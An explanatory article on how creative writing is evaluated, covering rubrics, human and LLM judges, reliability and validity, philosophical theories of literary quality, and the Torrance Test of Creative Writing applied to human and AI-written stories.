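# Evaluating Creative Writing: Datasets, Criteria and the Problem of Defining a Good Story

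## The parts of a creative writing evaluation

A creative writing evaluation is a procedure for deciding how good a piece of imaginative writing is, or which of several pieces is best. Teachers carry one out when they mark a student's short story, and prize juries do so when they choose a winner. Psychologists use such evaluations to study creativity. Companies that build large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now need them to tell whether a new model writes better fiction than the last one. A classroom mark and an automated test of thousands of stories have the same parts, and changing any part can change which story is judged best.

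### No answer key

The product of 17 and 24 is 408, so a marker with an answer key can see that 407 is wrong. Computer programs are harder to mark because two programmers can solve the same problem with very different code. A tester can still run both programs on test cases, which are inputs with known correct outputs, and check whether each one passes.

A marker learns little by comparing a story with a model answer, because a single prompt "can inspire countless valid stories", as Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) write in *LitBench*, a collection of story pairs for testing automated judges. Two excellent stories may share no event, character or sentence. This does not make judgements of fiction arbitrary. Fein and colleagues cite older work in psychology in which expert readers largely agreed on how to rank creative prose and poetry.

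AI developers call tasks of this sort "fuzzy". The term dates back to at least November 2024, when Jan Leike contrasted fuzzy tasks with "crisp" ones on his AI safety blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. More formal papers tend to use "verifiable" and "non-verifiable". *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) defines a task as verifiable when a checker can measure its correctness against a definitive ground truth, and as non-verifiable when the criteria are subjective, as with aesthetics or creativity.

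According to the LessWrong post *benchmarking real work*, a task can be fuzzy because its goal is unclear or because success is hard to check even when the goal is clear. Short stories have both problems. Readers want different things from them, and even if every reader only wanted a story that made them cry, someone would have to read each story and report whether it did. The post treats fuzziness as a matter of degree and finds plenty of it in software, where maintainers may reject a change that passes the tests. Stories, in turn, have a few features that are easy to check, such as word count.

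### Two stories and three judges

Suppose a magazine has room for one very short story and must choose between two. Its staff first need to decide what they mean by "better". The quality that an evaluation sets out to measure is called its construct, a term from educational testing. The *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), in the United States, defines this term and most of the others used here. Nobody can observe literary quality or creativity directly, so every later step is an indirect way to measure them. The magazine chooses literary quality. If it had chosen originality, it would have printed the other story, based on the scores below.

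The next part is the prompt, the instruction writers respond to. The magazine's prompt is "In sixty words or fewer, write a story about something borrowed." Two writers send in the stories below.

> *The Ladder.* Owen carried the ladder back the morning after the funeral. Mrs Pryce looked at it for some time. "He was always going to ask you for that," she said. "Eleven years." Then she looked up at her gutters, which were thick with leaves, and went in to put the kettle on while he climbed.

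> *Final Notice.* First notice: one umbrella. Second notice: one umbrella, and the rain that was in it. Third notice: one umbrella, the rain, the Tuesday. Final notice: keep the umbrella. We are writing about the Tuesday. People here now go straight from Monday to Wednesday, and some of them had appointments.

"The Ladder" has 54 words and "Final Notice" has 49. A limit of fifty would have put "The Ladder" out of the running before anyone read it. Limits like that occur in practice: one of the prompts in LitBench calls for a story with a twist ending in fifty words or fewer. (Readers there preferred a singer who takes her bow to thunderous applause and turns out to be in the shower. The losing story had Satan killing God in an asylum.)

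The magazine then picks three judges. The first is an editor, who serves as an expert reader, a judge with training or professional standing in writing. The second is a lay reader, someone without that background whom the magazine pays to rate texts online. The third is an LLM judge, a large language model instructed to score or compare texts.

All three judges work from a rubric, which is a written list of criteria with instructions for scoring each. A criterion is one named respect in which a judge assesses a text. This rubric gives up to ten points each for clarity, emotional effect and surprise. In *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?*, a survey of story evaluation, Yang and Jin (2024) name empathy and surprise among the aspects that personal preference can sway, so we can expect the judges to disagree somewhat. Their scores for clarity, emotional effect and surprise, in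 that order, are as follows.

| Judge | "The Ladder" | Total | "Final Notice" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor | 8, 6, 4 | 18 | 6, 7, 9 | 22 |
| Lay reader | 9, 8, 6 | 23 | 4, 5, 7 | 16 |
| LLM judge | 9, 7, 6 | 22 | 7, 7, 9 | 23 |
| All three | 26, 21, 16 | 63 | 17, 19, 25 | 61 |

The magazine adds everything up, and "The Ladder" wins by 63 points to 61.

Small changes to the evaluation would make "The Ladder" lose. If the rubric gives surprise double weight, "Final Notice" wins by 86 to 79. If the magazine drops clarity, on the view that a good story may be hard to follow, "Final Notice" wins by 44 to 37. If a second editor with the first one's taste replaces the lay reader, it wins by 67 to 58. It also wins if the magazine keeps every score but counts judges instead of points, since two of the three judges gave it the higher total. Counting points gives a different result because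 the lay reader preferred "The Ladder" by seven points, while the other two preferred "Final Notice" by only four points and one.

That one-point difference may also be unreliable. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.1 grade short stories out of 100 and found that its repeated grades for the same text had a standard deviation of four to five points. One point out of thirty is equivalent to a little over three out of 100. If the magazine's LLM judge is about as noisy, a second run could easily reverse its vote and therefore the majority.

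Real evaluations have also produced opposite results depending on who judged. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had writers from leading creative writing programmes and three LLMs write short passages in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. Judges then made pairwise comparisons, choosing the better of two passages without knowing which was which. When the models had only a prompt to work from, the 28 expert judges preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases, while the 131 lay judges preferred the AI writing. Their explanations suggest that the two groups were judging different qualities. Lay judges often wrote that a passage was easier to follow, while experts wrote about narrative voice, imagery and the inner life of characters. After the researchers trained the models further on each author's complete works, the experts also preferred the AI passages,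 in 62% of cases, so the choice of judges mattered less for these texts.

A rubric may also change a judge's opinion of a story, not just record it. The magazine could have asked its judges only for one overall verdict, called a holistic judgement. In *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity*, Sathya, Huang and Cheng (2026) collected immediate and reflective judgements of AI-written stories from 115 readers, using a scheme with four components, including novelty and resonance. Reflection substantially changed the ratings. It also changed inter-rater agreement, which is how closely different judges' verdicts on the same texts match.

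### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far a score would stay the same if somebody repeated the measurement, which for stories means using other judges or other prompts. Validity is how far a score reflects the construct that its users take it to measure. A score can be perfectly reliable and still not be valid, as when a bathroom scale reads 75 kilos every time a 70-kilo person steps on it.

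The scale can still show which of two people is heavier, or whether a diet is working, because the extra five kilos cancel out. For this reason Macmillan's *Measurements, accurate and inaccurate*, part of a statistics textbook, describes a scale with a constant error as biased but still a valid way of measuring weight. Its example of a reliable measurement without validity comes from the nineteenth century, when the surgeon Paul Broca filled skulls with lead shot and weighed the shot. This gave dependable figures for skull volume, but people took them as a measure of intelligence, to which skull volume turned out to be unrelated. NCME's definition covers both examples because it attaches validity to a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use, so the scale can be suitable for comparing two people but not for working out a dose of medicine by body weight.

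An LLM judge that gave every story ten extra points would not change the ranking, but one that gave extra points only to some stories could. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that found an error of roughly this kind. Human evaluators and an LLM judge rated human and AI stories without knowing who had written what. Across eleven dimensions of creativity, the human ratings differed significantly on only two, authenticity and elaboration, both in favour of the AI stories. The LLM judge strongly favoured the AI stories. A judge with this bias could produce the same ranking every time and still be a poor guide to what people think.

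Calling the LLM judge wrong here means choosing to treat human readers as the standard. Stories have no equivalent of the certified weight used to test a bathroom scale, so the case for an evaluation's validity has to rest on indirect evidence.

Human judges have trouble with reliability too. In *Judge's Essay*, Molly Cross-Blanchard (2026) described ranking the shortlist for a fiction contest at the Canadian magazine *PRISM international*. She moved stories up and down, and on and off the list, for days, until the moment she submitted it, but the winning story held first place from her first reading. If other judges work the same way, a first prize is more reliable than the last place on a shortlist.

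Nobody can observe quality directly, so every score measures a proxy, which can differ from quality. The preferences in LitBench come from upvotes on Reddit, where users post stories in answer to prompts. In the pairs that Fein and colleagues first assembled, the story with more upvotes was longer 65% of the time. Longer stories may be better on average, or readers may reward visible effort. The researchers removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner, so that a model trained on the data could not succeed just by picking the longer text.

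### What people use the scores for

A teacher who wants a student's next story to be better needs a separate mark for each criterion, which NCME calls analytic scoring, because the student can't tell what to fix from a total of 18 out of 30. An examiner who awards a final grade cares more about whether another examiner would have given the same one.

Prize juries need to identify only the best entries, though they may have to find them among thousands. The 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize chose its overall winner, Jamir Nazir's "The Serpent in the Grove", from 7,806 entries, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026). After Nazir won the Caribbean regional prize, readers alleged online that AI had written the story, and the magazine *Granta* ended its partnership with the prize. The Commonwealth Foundation reviewed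 the regional winners' drafts, notes and timestamped documents and concluded that the winners had not used AI. No score for the story could have settled the dispute, because the jury had judged the text and the dispute was about who wrote it, which matters for a prize that honours a writer.

Companies and researchers who compare AI models care about the average over many stories, since one brilliant story could be luck. They usually build a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with a fixed way of scoring the results. They can also let the public vote between outputs, as the website Chatbot Arena does for chatbots in general. Liu considers this approach for fiction in *when llms can write fiction, how will we know?* but doubts that the average person can reliably judge current models' creative writing.

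Training is the most demanding use. In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses to prompts and a reward function gives each response a numerical score. Training then adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

For mathematics and code, a program can produce the score by checking the answer. For stories, developers need a substitute. One is a reward model, which learns from human preferences to output a score. Another is a rubric, where an LLM judge scores each criterion and a formula combines the results into one reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes this method as heavily dependent on the quality of the judge. Developers often train on tasks that a program can check alongside tasks that it can't. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes using rule-based checkers for code and logic, and, for tasks that no program can check, a reward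 model that estimates how likely each response is to beat a fixed reference response.

Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task's results are to verify, the easier it is to train an AI on that task. His conditions for easy verification include general agreement on what a good solution is, checks that take seconds, the ability to check many solutions at once, and a close match between the check and true quality. An LLM judge can score many stories quickly, which explains much of its appeal to developers. But it does not make readers agree on what a good story is, and it is unclear whether its scores track quality.

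Errors also do more harm in training than elsewhere. A teacher who overrates long stories misgrades a few students, but a reward model that overrates them trains another model to write long stories, and the scores keep rising whether or not the stories improve. Over-optimisation means pushing a proxy score past the point where true quality stops rising or falls. Ye and Benton saw it within a few hundred training steps.

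## Competing definitions of a good story

Anyone who says that training has over-optimised a score assumes that stories have a true quality which the score no longer tracks. Philosophers, critics and psychologists disagree about what that quality is, so evaluators who follow different definitions may choose different stories as the best.

Suppose the magazine now has to choose between two longer pieces. *Night Ferry* is a plainly written thriller about a ship's engineer who finds that someone has chained up the lifeboats. Most people who start it finish it in one sitting. *Salt Register* is a prose poem in which a widow lists what the sea has left at her door. It runs for a page and a half without a paragraph break. Most readers give up on it, but a few read it a dozen times.

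### Qualified critics

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), tried to reconcile two beliefs that seem to conflict. One is that beauty is a feeling in the reader, not a property of the text, so nobody's response can be false. The other is that some opinions about books are absurd. Anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby equal to Milton would seem as wrong as someone who thought a molehill was as high as Tenerife. Hume argued that people share the same basic responses, but most are poor readers.

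Hume illustrated good criticism with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a barrel of wine. One thinks it good apart from a hint of leather, the other good apart from a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the emptied barrel turns out to contain an old key on a leather thong. Good critics likewise notice small things that other people miss. Hume called this ability delicacy, and said critics also need practice, wide comparison, good sense and freedom from prejudice. His standard of taste is the "joint verdict" of people with all five qualities. He thought a critic also needs a calm mind and more than one reading, because the hurry of a first reading hides how the parts fit together. Crowd workers who read a story once, under time pressure, fall well short of these conditions.

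The best-known objection is that the definition is circular. In the philosopher Peter Kivy's version, good works are the ones good critics approve, good critics are the ones with the five qualities, and critics with the five qualities are the ones who approve good works. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, replies that Hume had a separate way to identify good works, the test of time. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleased readers in Paris and London two thousand years later. People can draw rough rules about what pleases from such works, and a critic can use a rule to show a doubter what he overlooked, much as the key did in the wine story. Windsor's example is the oversized hand of a disciple in Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*.

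This removes the circularity from Hume's argument, but it doesn't help much in judging a story written last week. The test of time can also take a long time to settle an artist's reputation. Windsor concedes that Caravaggio was out of favour from the mid-seventeenth century until the early twentieth.

Kivy raised a further worry, that somebody must first judge who has good sense and delicacy. Hume treated this as a question of fact, open to argument and evidence, so an evaluator could test candidates for these qualities. Candidates could read stories with small planted faults, since Hume thought that faint flavours in a mixture test a palate better than strong ones. Those who found the faults would become the judges. But people who are good at spotting faults may not be good at recognising a great story that has some.

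Hume also did not expect good critics to agree about everything. He thought a reader might love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and he called such differences blameless because no standard could settle them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* adds that critics can also disagree because works belong to different species of beauty. It makes sense to rank Milton above Ogilby, since both wrote poetry, but not to rank Milton against a prose writer such as Joseph Addison. Scholars still dispute whether Hume's ideal critics would ever disagree. On the more natural reading, he offers a ranking within each kind of writing, which is firm where works differ widely in quality and looser elsewhere. *Night Ferry* and *Salt Register* may not belong to the same kind.

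### Rules and their limits

Immanuel Kant also based taste on feeling, but he wrote that a judgement of taste, such as calling a poem beautiful, claims everyone's agreement "just as if it were objective". Someone who says a wine is pleasant, by contrast, can add "to me". Yet no rule can force others to agree that a poem is beautiful. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2004), Kant held that each person must judge from their own feeling, free of constraint by concepts. He imagined hearing a poem that did not please him, and said he would stop his ears if its admirer cited famous critics and their rules to prove it beautiful.

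The section headings of Kant's *Critique of Judgement* outline what entitles anyone to demand agreement. The demand presupposes a "common sense", a capacity to respond that all people share, without which the necessity of agreement is only subjective. But two readers who disagree about *Salt Register* have the same right to demand each other's assent, and neither has a way to settle the dispute. An evaluator who followed Kant would have every judge read the text and give a holistic judgement, without using a rubric or seeing what the others thought. Disagreement would suggest that somebody had misjudged, but wouldn't show who.

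Frank Sibley's "Aesthetic Concepts" (1959) makes a narrower claim that bears more directly on rubrics. Anyone can see that a story has short sentences, four characters and a first-person narrator, but a person needs some taste to apply words such as "graceful", "delicate" and "lifeless" correctly. Sibley agreed that a passage owes its grace to plain features like its words and their order, and that a small change to them can destroy it. But he argued that no list of plain features, however long, guarantees grace. Short sentences and few adjectives make one page taut and another flat. Plain features can at most rule out an aesthetic quality, as when a painting entirely in pale pastels can't be garish.

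Ted Cohen later objected that the two vocabularies do not separate neatly, since people apply a word like "graceful" in easy cases without any special sensitivity. Even if he is right, the hard cases remain, and prize juries meet to decide those. Sibley thought that critics in such cases can point to a rhythm or a repeated image and often get others to see what they mean. A rubric can direct attention in the same way, but it can't become a checklist that a judge fills in by counting.

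In *Aesthetics* (1958), Monroe Beardsley proposed unity, complexity and intensity as general criteria for judging art. Intensity meant how strongly a work has some quality, such as gloom or tenderness. He argued that if unity is a reason to praise one novel, it must count in favour of other novels too. Narrower features are less dependable, since a comic scene can deepen one tragedy and spoil another. Beardsley used the general criteria to explain such differences, so the comic scene is a flaw where it breaks the play's unity.

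Sibley came to accept a version of Beardsley's view in the 1980s, but warned that merits can interfere with each other within a single work. He had already identified the main difficulty, which is that it takes taste to judge whether a work is "unified", so two judges using the same three criteria can still disagree. The criteria can also conflict. Adding a subplot often makes a story more complex but less unified, and Beardsley's scheme doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other, so anyone who builds a rubric from it has to choose the weights.

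### What a text does to its readers

On a reader-centred view, a good story affects its readers in a worthwhile way, such as by absorbing them, frightening them or changing how they see a parent. This view is appealing because a ghost story that frightens nobody has failed, however unified it is. Some critics go further and say that readers also produce much of a story's meaning.

Readers can disagree even about a story's logic, which sounds like one of the less personal criteria. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (Liu, Muston and colleagues, 2026) reports how three annotators rated very short stories. In one, Evan goes to a shop to buy a bicycle, finds that he has forgotten his money, and looks for something else he could afford. Two annotators gave the story full marks for logic, and one of them reasoned that Evan had forgotten the large sum for the bicycle but might still have his everyday cash.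 The third gave it the lowest mark, because a man with no money can't afford anything. Both readings fit the text. Across 200 stories, each annotator's ratings for logic had an average correlation of only 0.24 with the median of the other two.

Liu and colleagues think it is impossible to find universally good storytelling, because bedtime stories, for example, shouldn't be suspenseful and stories about genocide shouldn't be entertaining. They propose instead to measure whether a text is a story at all, by counting stages such as a disruption, someone's recognition of it and an attempt to put things right. A dull story with every stage gets full marks. Any text without a disruption gets one out of five, and *Salt Register*, which is a list, might get that score.

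In "The Affective Fallacy" (1949), William Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued that reader-centred criticism confuses a poem with its results. A report that someone cried reflects that person's circumstances as much as the poem, and a critic who collects such reports ends up no longer discussing the poem. The objection is fair when the reader was tired or grieving. It has less force against the averaged responses of many readers, although averaging raises the question of which readers to include.

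The definition of a good story matters because people want very different things from fiction. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) examines 573,453 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, which users had agreed to make public. About 34% contained a request for fiction. Of those, 49% asked for fanfiction, which reuses characters from existing books, games or shows, and 27% asked for something sexually explicit. Many users knew in some detail what they wanted, as the median opening request was 103 words long. One user asked thousands of times for nearly the same scene, in which a video game character goes into labour in a school clubroom. Another kept rewriting a request for a time-travel romance, making the heroine's scarf magical in some versions.

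Gupta and colleagues point out that researchers often mark AI stories down for cliché and predictability, which may be what these users asked for. They also use the data to examine the writer Ted Chiang's argument that art requires choices at every scale and that a person who types a prompt makes very few. Fanfiction readers may care mainly about the large choices, such as who falls in love with whom, and be content to let a machine write the sentences.

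These figures support only limited conclusions. Two percent of the fiction users account for more than 80% of the fiction conversations, and if each user counts only once, the share of fiction falls from 34% to 7.1%. The users may also differ from other readers. It is unclear whether people who repeat a request loved the last story or disliked it and want another try. A request is also weak evidence of what someone thinks is good, because a person can want a familiar romance while believing that *Middlemarch* is the better book. Still, the data make it hard to treat predictability as a fault in every kind of story. Other users want surprise. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of the chatbot service Character.AI, quotes a Reddit user who finds writing more fun with chatbots because their replies make things "a little more surprising".

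A reader-centred evaluator should therefore recruit a story's intended readers and ask about their experience rather than the story's technique. This produces a separate ranking for each audience or, at the extreme, for each person. Yang and Jin recommend taking personal preference into account when the purpose is to recommend stories or help people search for them.

### Whether it matters who wrote it

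Wimsatt and Beardsley thought readers did not need to know who wrote a story to judge it. In "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946), they argued that an author's intention is neither available nor desirable as a standard for judging a literary work, and that a published poem belongs to the public and should be judged by its text. Their view has lasted outside universities too. Liberties' *The Birth of the Author* (2026) describes the idea that "true" fans of Elena Ferrante, who writes under a pseudonym, do not care who she is.

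For practical reasons, even Hume's unprejudiced critic needs to know something that isn't in the text. Hume wanted critics to consider only the object in front of them, because friendship and envy distort judgement. But in the same paragraph he told them to take the position of the audience for whom the author wrote. A critic who ignored this would condemn an old speech for failing to please people its speaker never met.

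Kendall Walton made the fullest case for context in "Categories of Art" (1970). He imagined a society without painting but with an art form called guernicas. They all have the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica*, but each has a different surface that rises and falls like a landscape. People there would notice the flatness of Picasso's version and find it cold and lifeless, whereas we take flatness for granted in paintings, notice the shapes, and find it violent. The same object's aesthetic qualities therefore change with the category in which people see it. Walton also argued that some categories are correct and others mistaken, depending partly on history, including what the artist intended and which categories the artist's society recognised. Category matters in fiction too, where an unsolved murder is a serious defect in a detective story but normal in a literary novel.

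A defender of text-only judging can accept nearly all of this and still hide the author's name. Walton's judge needs to know the kind of work and the tradition it comes from, and an evaluator can print "prose poem, 2026" at the top of the page. Stories by AI models are a harder case, because if AI fiction becomes an established category with its own usual features, hiding the author also hides the category.

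In *Of Course It's Fair to Judge AI Outputs Differently than Human Art*, the novelist Lincoln Michel (2026) takes the contextual view further. He argues that we rightly think less of a memoir after learning that its author made it up, or of a novel after learning that it is largely plagiarised. He adds that we would think more of a fantasy novel about a fellowship and a dark lord that inspired Tolkien than of an equally good one that copied him. A reader who enjoyed a story may also change their mind after learning that a computer generated it, as a diner may after learning that a dish has different ingredients from those on the menu.

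The best reply is that several of these cases involve a broken promise. A jury can take back a prize for fraud without deciding that the writing is any worse. The philosopher Anthony Cross raises a similar issue about an AI-generated image that won an art competition. The judges did not know how the entrant had made it, and Cross borrows a phrase from Denis Dutton's work on forgery, "misrepresentation of achievement". This is a serious charge against the entry if the prize honours achievements, but a charge only against the entrant if it honours images. Michel himself says that the quality of AI art is largely irrelevant to his feelings about it, because he doesn't want to spend a limited life reading what a program generates. A critic who judges only the text can accept that as a reason not to read a story and still call the story good.

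Others place the value of writing even further from the text. In *Proposals Toward the End of Writing*, Tulathimutte (2016) presents the argument that literature is communication, so a book with no mind behind it has no point, and then begins to question it. The novelist Brandon Sanderson, quoted in Willison (2026), calls the finished book "a receipt" for the writer's work and says that the most important change art makes is in the artist. If he is right, no judge can find that change by reading the text. His view suits a teacher better than a jury, because a teacher is trying to change the student.

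Judging a story by its authorship also requires knowing who or what wrote it, and people often only suspect they know. *The Part About the Machines* (Tipismana Urbano, 2026) discusses a report in *El País* that Pangram, an AI-text detector, had rated an award-winning Peruvian novel 99% AI-generated. *Is It or Isn't It?* (Literary Hub, 2026) covers a suggestion in *The Atlantic* that the writer of a Caine Prize-winning story had probably used AI. These are allegations, and a contextual judge who acts on a false one penalises a person for work they did. Hiding the author avoids that risk, along with the bias found in experiments that put different author labels on the same text. It has few drawbacks for someone comparing the prose of two AI models, but more for a prize that exists to support writers.

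### Novelty plus value

Psychologists who study creativity mostly define it by two requirements. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger call them originality and effectiveness in "The Standard Definition of Creativity" (2012), and many others call them novelty and value. The novelty requirement excludes a perfect copy of *Hamlet*, and the value requirement excludes a page of random letters, which is new but worthless. Kant had already noted in the eighteenth century that nonsense can be original.

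The definition covers only creativity, so a magazine that wants literary quality could reject it as irrelevant. Even for creativity, both value and novelty are hard to judge. Deciding what has value raises every dispute above, and psychologists commonly leave that decision to a panel of experts. Novelty depends on what the judge has already read. *Salt Register* will startle a judge who has never read a story in the form of a list, but it may seem familiar to one who edits a poetry magazine. Michel's example of the two fantasy novels also applies here, since nobody can tell the forerunner from the imitation without knowing which came first. An evaluation of creativity that hides the author's identity may therefore still have to reveal the story's date.

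If novelty and usefulness are added together, a very useful copy can still score well. Dean Keith Simonton (2012) instead scored novelty, usefulness and surprise from zero to one and multiplied them, so that a zero for any of them makes the whole score zero. Random letters and a copied *Hamlet* therefore both score zero, but a superb story in a well-worn form also scores close to zero.

### Ranking the thriller and the prose poem

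Choosing one of these definitions also commits an evaluator to a view of how to run the evaluation. The methods described below are partly inferred, because most of these philosophers never considered how to run an evaluation.

| Definition | Who should judge? | Is a rubric possible? | Hide the author? | Can one ranking exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hume: verdict of qualified critics | Practised critics who pass a test of skill | As a help in settling disputes | Yes, but reveal the intended audience | Within a genre, where gaps are wide |
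| Kant: agreement without rules | Each reader, from their own reading | No | Yes, to keep out reputation | In principle, but nobody could prove it |
| Sibley: no sufficient list of features | People with taste in that kind of writing | Only to direct attention | Left open | Left open |
| Beardsley: unity, complexity, intensity | Careful readers | Yes | Yes | Once somebody has set the weights |
| Reader-centred: effect on readers | The intended readers | Yes, about their responses | Only if real readers would not know either | One per audience |
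| Contextual: the work in its setting | People who know the tradition | Yes, with room for history | No, or reveal at least the category | One per category |
| Psychologists: novelty plus value | People who have read widely | Yes, with two scores | Yes, but reveal the date | Once somebody has chosen a formula |

The magazine can try four of the definitions on its two pieces. For the first, it asks five critics who know both thrillers and prose poetry. Three prefer *Salt Register* and two prefer *Night Ferry*. Hume would want to know why they disagree before counting votes. If the two had missed how the last object on the widow's list changes the meaning of the first, and changed their minds when somebody pointed it out, *Salt Register* wins. If they had noticed it and just like plots better, Hume would consider the difference blameless, and neither piece wins.

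Next, the critics score both pieces out of ten on Beardsley's criteria of unity, complexity and intensity. The thriller, *Night Ferry*, gets 9, 4 and 7, and the prose poem, *Salt Register*, gets 6, 9 and 7, so *Salt Register* wins by 22 points to 20. If the magazine counts unity twice, *Night Ferry* wins by 29 to 28.

The magazine then takes the reader-centred view and asks a hundred subscribers to rate, out of ten, how much each piece affected them. Everyone gives *Night Ferry* a 7. Twenty people give *Salt Register* a 10 and eighty give it a 3, for an average of 4.4. The thriller wins on average, but the magazine might prefer *Salt Register* because it affected a fifth of its readers deeply.

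When creativity is defined as novelty plus value, the ranking of the two pieces depends on how the scores are combined. Value is the subscribers' average score, which is 0.7 for the thriller *Night Ferry* and 0.44 for the prose poem *Salt Register*. Well-read judges rate the thriller's novelty at 0.2 and the prose poem's at only 0.4, because its list form is familiar to them. Multiplying novelty by value gives *Night Ferry* 0.14 and *Salt Register* about 0.18, so the prose poem ranks as more creative. Adding them gives 0.9 and 0.84, so the thriller ranks higher.

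## Turning quality into written criteria

Judges need instructions whichever definition of a good story an evaluator adopts. Writing them involves deciding whom to consult, which suggestions to merge and how to word each question.

In *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues describe in unusual detail how they built the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, a set of 14 yes/no questions about a short story.

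### From 126 suggestions to 14 questions

The psychologist E. Paul Torrance's tests of creative thinking, published in 1966, give people open-ended problems, such as finding unusual uses for an object. Scorers look for fluency (how many meaningful ideas a person has), flexibility (how many kinds of idea), originality and elaboration (how much detail). Chakrabarty and colleagues wanted to judge finished stories, partly because people can't observe a language model's creative process in a way they can understand. They kept Torrance's four headings and asked writers what each might mean in fiction.

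They recruited eight experts: three university teachers of creative writing, three postgraduate fiction students, a young adult novelist and a screenwriter. Each had 20 minutes to write up to five measures under each heading, with no story in front of them. They then read a very short story from *The New Yorker* and revised their lists. This produced 126 measures with a lot of overlap. One expert wanted "3D characters", for example, and another asked whether the piece made a flat character complex.

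Three of the researchers sorted the measures separately, then discussed them until they had 14 groups. From each group they kept the most fully worded suggestion, and GPT-4 rephrased it as a yes/no question if it wasn't one already. GPT-4 also drafted a longer explanation of each question for experts to check and correct.

The panel had only eight members, and their influence was uneven. One lecturer's suggestions appear in at least ten of the 14 groups, and he was the only source for two of them, the tests of endings and of emotional balance. The headings also differ in meaning from Torrance's. Fluency now covers pacing, metaphor and endings, so evidence that Torrance's own tests work is only weak evidence that these tests do.

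### What the experts found

Ten other experts then applied the tests to 48 stories. Twelve came from *The New Yorker*, by authors including Haruki Murakami and Annie Ernaux. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 wrote the other 36 from one-sentence summaries of the same plots. The researchers had the models lengthen their drafts until each was within 200 words of the original. Three experts judged each story without knowing who had written it, and gave a reason for every answer.

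The table shows how often the experts answered yes for the professional stories and for the best-scoring model on each test. The last column is Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement, with 0 meaning no more than expected by chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Test | A story passes if... | Professionals | Best model | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fluency** | | | | |
| Pacing | it speeds up and slows down time in a balanced way | 94% | 61% | 0.39 |
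| Scene and exposition | it balances dramatised scenes with summary | 92% | 58% | 0.27 |
| Language | it uses idiom, metaphor or allusion with sophistication | 89% | 36% | 0.37 |
| Ending | the end feels natural and earned | 92% | 33% | 0.48 |
| Coherence | its elements form a unified, engaging, satisfying whole | 92% | 56% | 0.27 |
| **Flexibility** | | | | |
| Perspective and voice | it offers diverse viewpoints, and any unlikeable characters convince | 72% | 19% | 0.44 |
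| Emotion | it balances inner life with outward action | 92% | 36% | 0.32 |
| Structure | its turns are both surprising and appropriate | 89% | 31% | 0.39 |
| **Originality** | | | | |
| Theme and content | an average reader would get an original idea from it | 75% | 19% | 0.66 |
| Thought | it has no clichés | 92% | 44% | 0.40 |
| Form | its form is original | 64% | 8% | 0.41 |
| **Elaboration** | | | | |
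| World and setting | its world is believable to the senses | 94% | 58% | 0.33 |
| Character | every character is as complex as the story needs | 61% | 17% | 0.31 |
| Rhetorical complexity | it has subtext as well as a surface meaning | 89% | 11% | 0.66 |

Kappa averaged 0.41, usually considered moderate agreement. The experts agreed more about totals: the number of tests each expert passed a story on correlated at 0.69. Agreement between judges is evidence of reliability, though Chakrabarty and colleagues say it confirms the test's validity. This set of stories also made it easier to agree on totals, because the professional stories passed 84.7% of the tests on average, against 9% for GPT-3.5, 28% for GPT-4 and 30% for Claude. Judges who could tell the *New Yorker* stories from those by 2023 chatbots would produce similar totals even if they agreed on little else.

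The model scores are now out of date, and the original comparison was uneven. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) points out that the human stories were all highly literary, with no casual or middling work, which may exaggerate the gap. Further training has since reversed experts' preference for human prose, as in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) estimates that readers with postgraduate training in writing would choose a further-trained model's passage over a human expert's 58% of the time for quality and 74% of the time for fidelity to the author's style. But those readers compared excerpts without using the 14 tests, so the results don't show how many tests a newer model's story would pass.

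### Scales, fresh criteria and readers' comments

A yes/no question can't distinguish an ending that barely works from a superb one. A rating scale can, but judges need to know what a 7 means. Liu, Bahja and Lee (2026), in *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts*, turned the 14 questions into scales from 1 to 10 and described several of the points, so that 6 meant "mixed" and 10 meant ready for publication. They dropped one of their three LLM judges, which still gave a 10 in 93% of cases. Chakrabarty and colleagues had chosen yes/no answers after reading research that found that adding points to a scale makes it neither more reliable nor more valid.

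A scoring scale also determines how much each criterion counts, which is easy to overlook. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) uses a Korean essay rubric with 16 criteria and 100 points. Creative content earns either 10 points or none, so this single yes/no decision counts as much as the essay's entire organisation.

Another approach is to write new criteria for every prompt. *WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) used an LLM to write five criteria, with descriptions and scoring levels, for each of 1,239 writing tasks. A judge model scores a response out of ten on each criterion, and the final score is the average. A request for a bedtime story can then have a criterion about soothing a child, which would make no sense for a war story.

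To test the method, five trained annotators compared pairs of responses to 300 of the tasks. With criteria written for each task, LLM judges agreed with the annotators 79% or 87% of the time, depending on the model. With one fixed list for all writing, agreement was 69% or 65%. Lists that experts had written for each field did worst, at 40% and 59%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the variety of tasks within a field.

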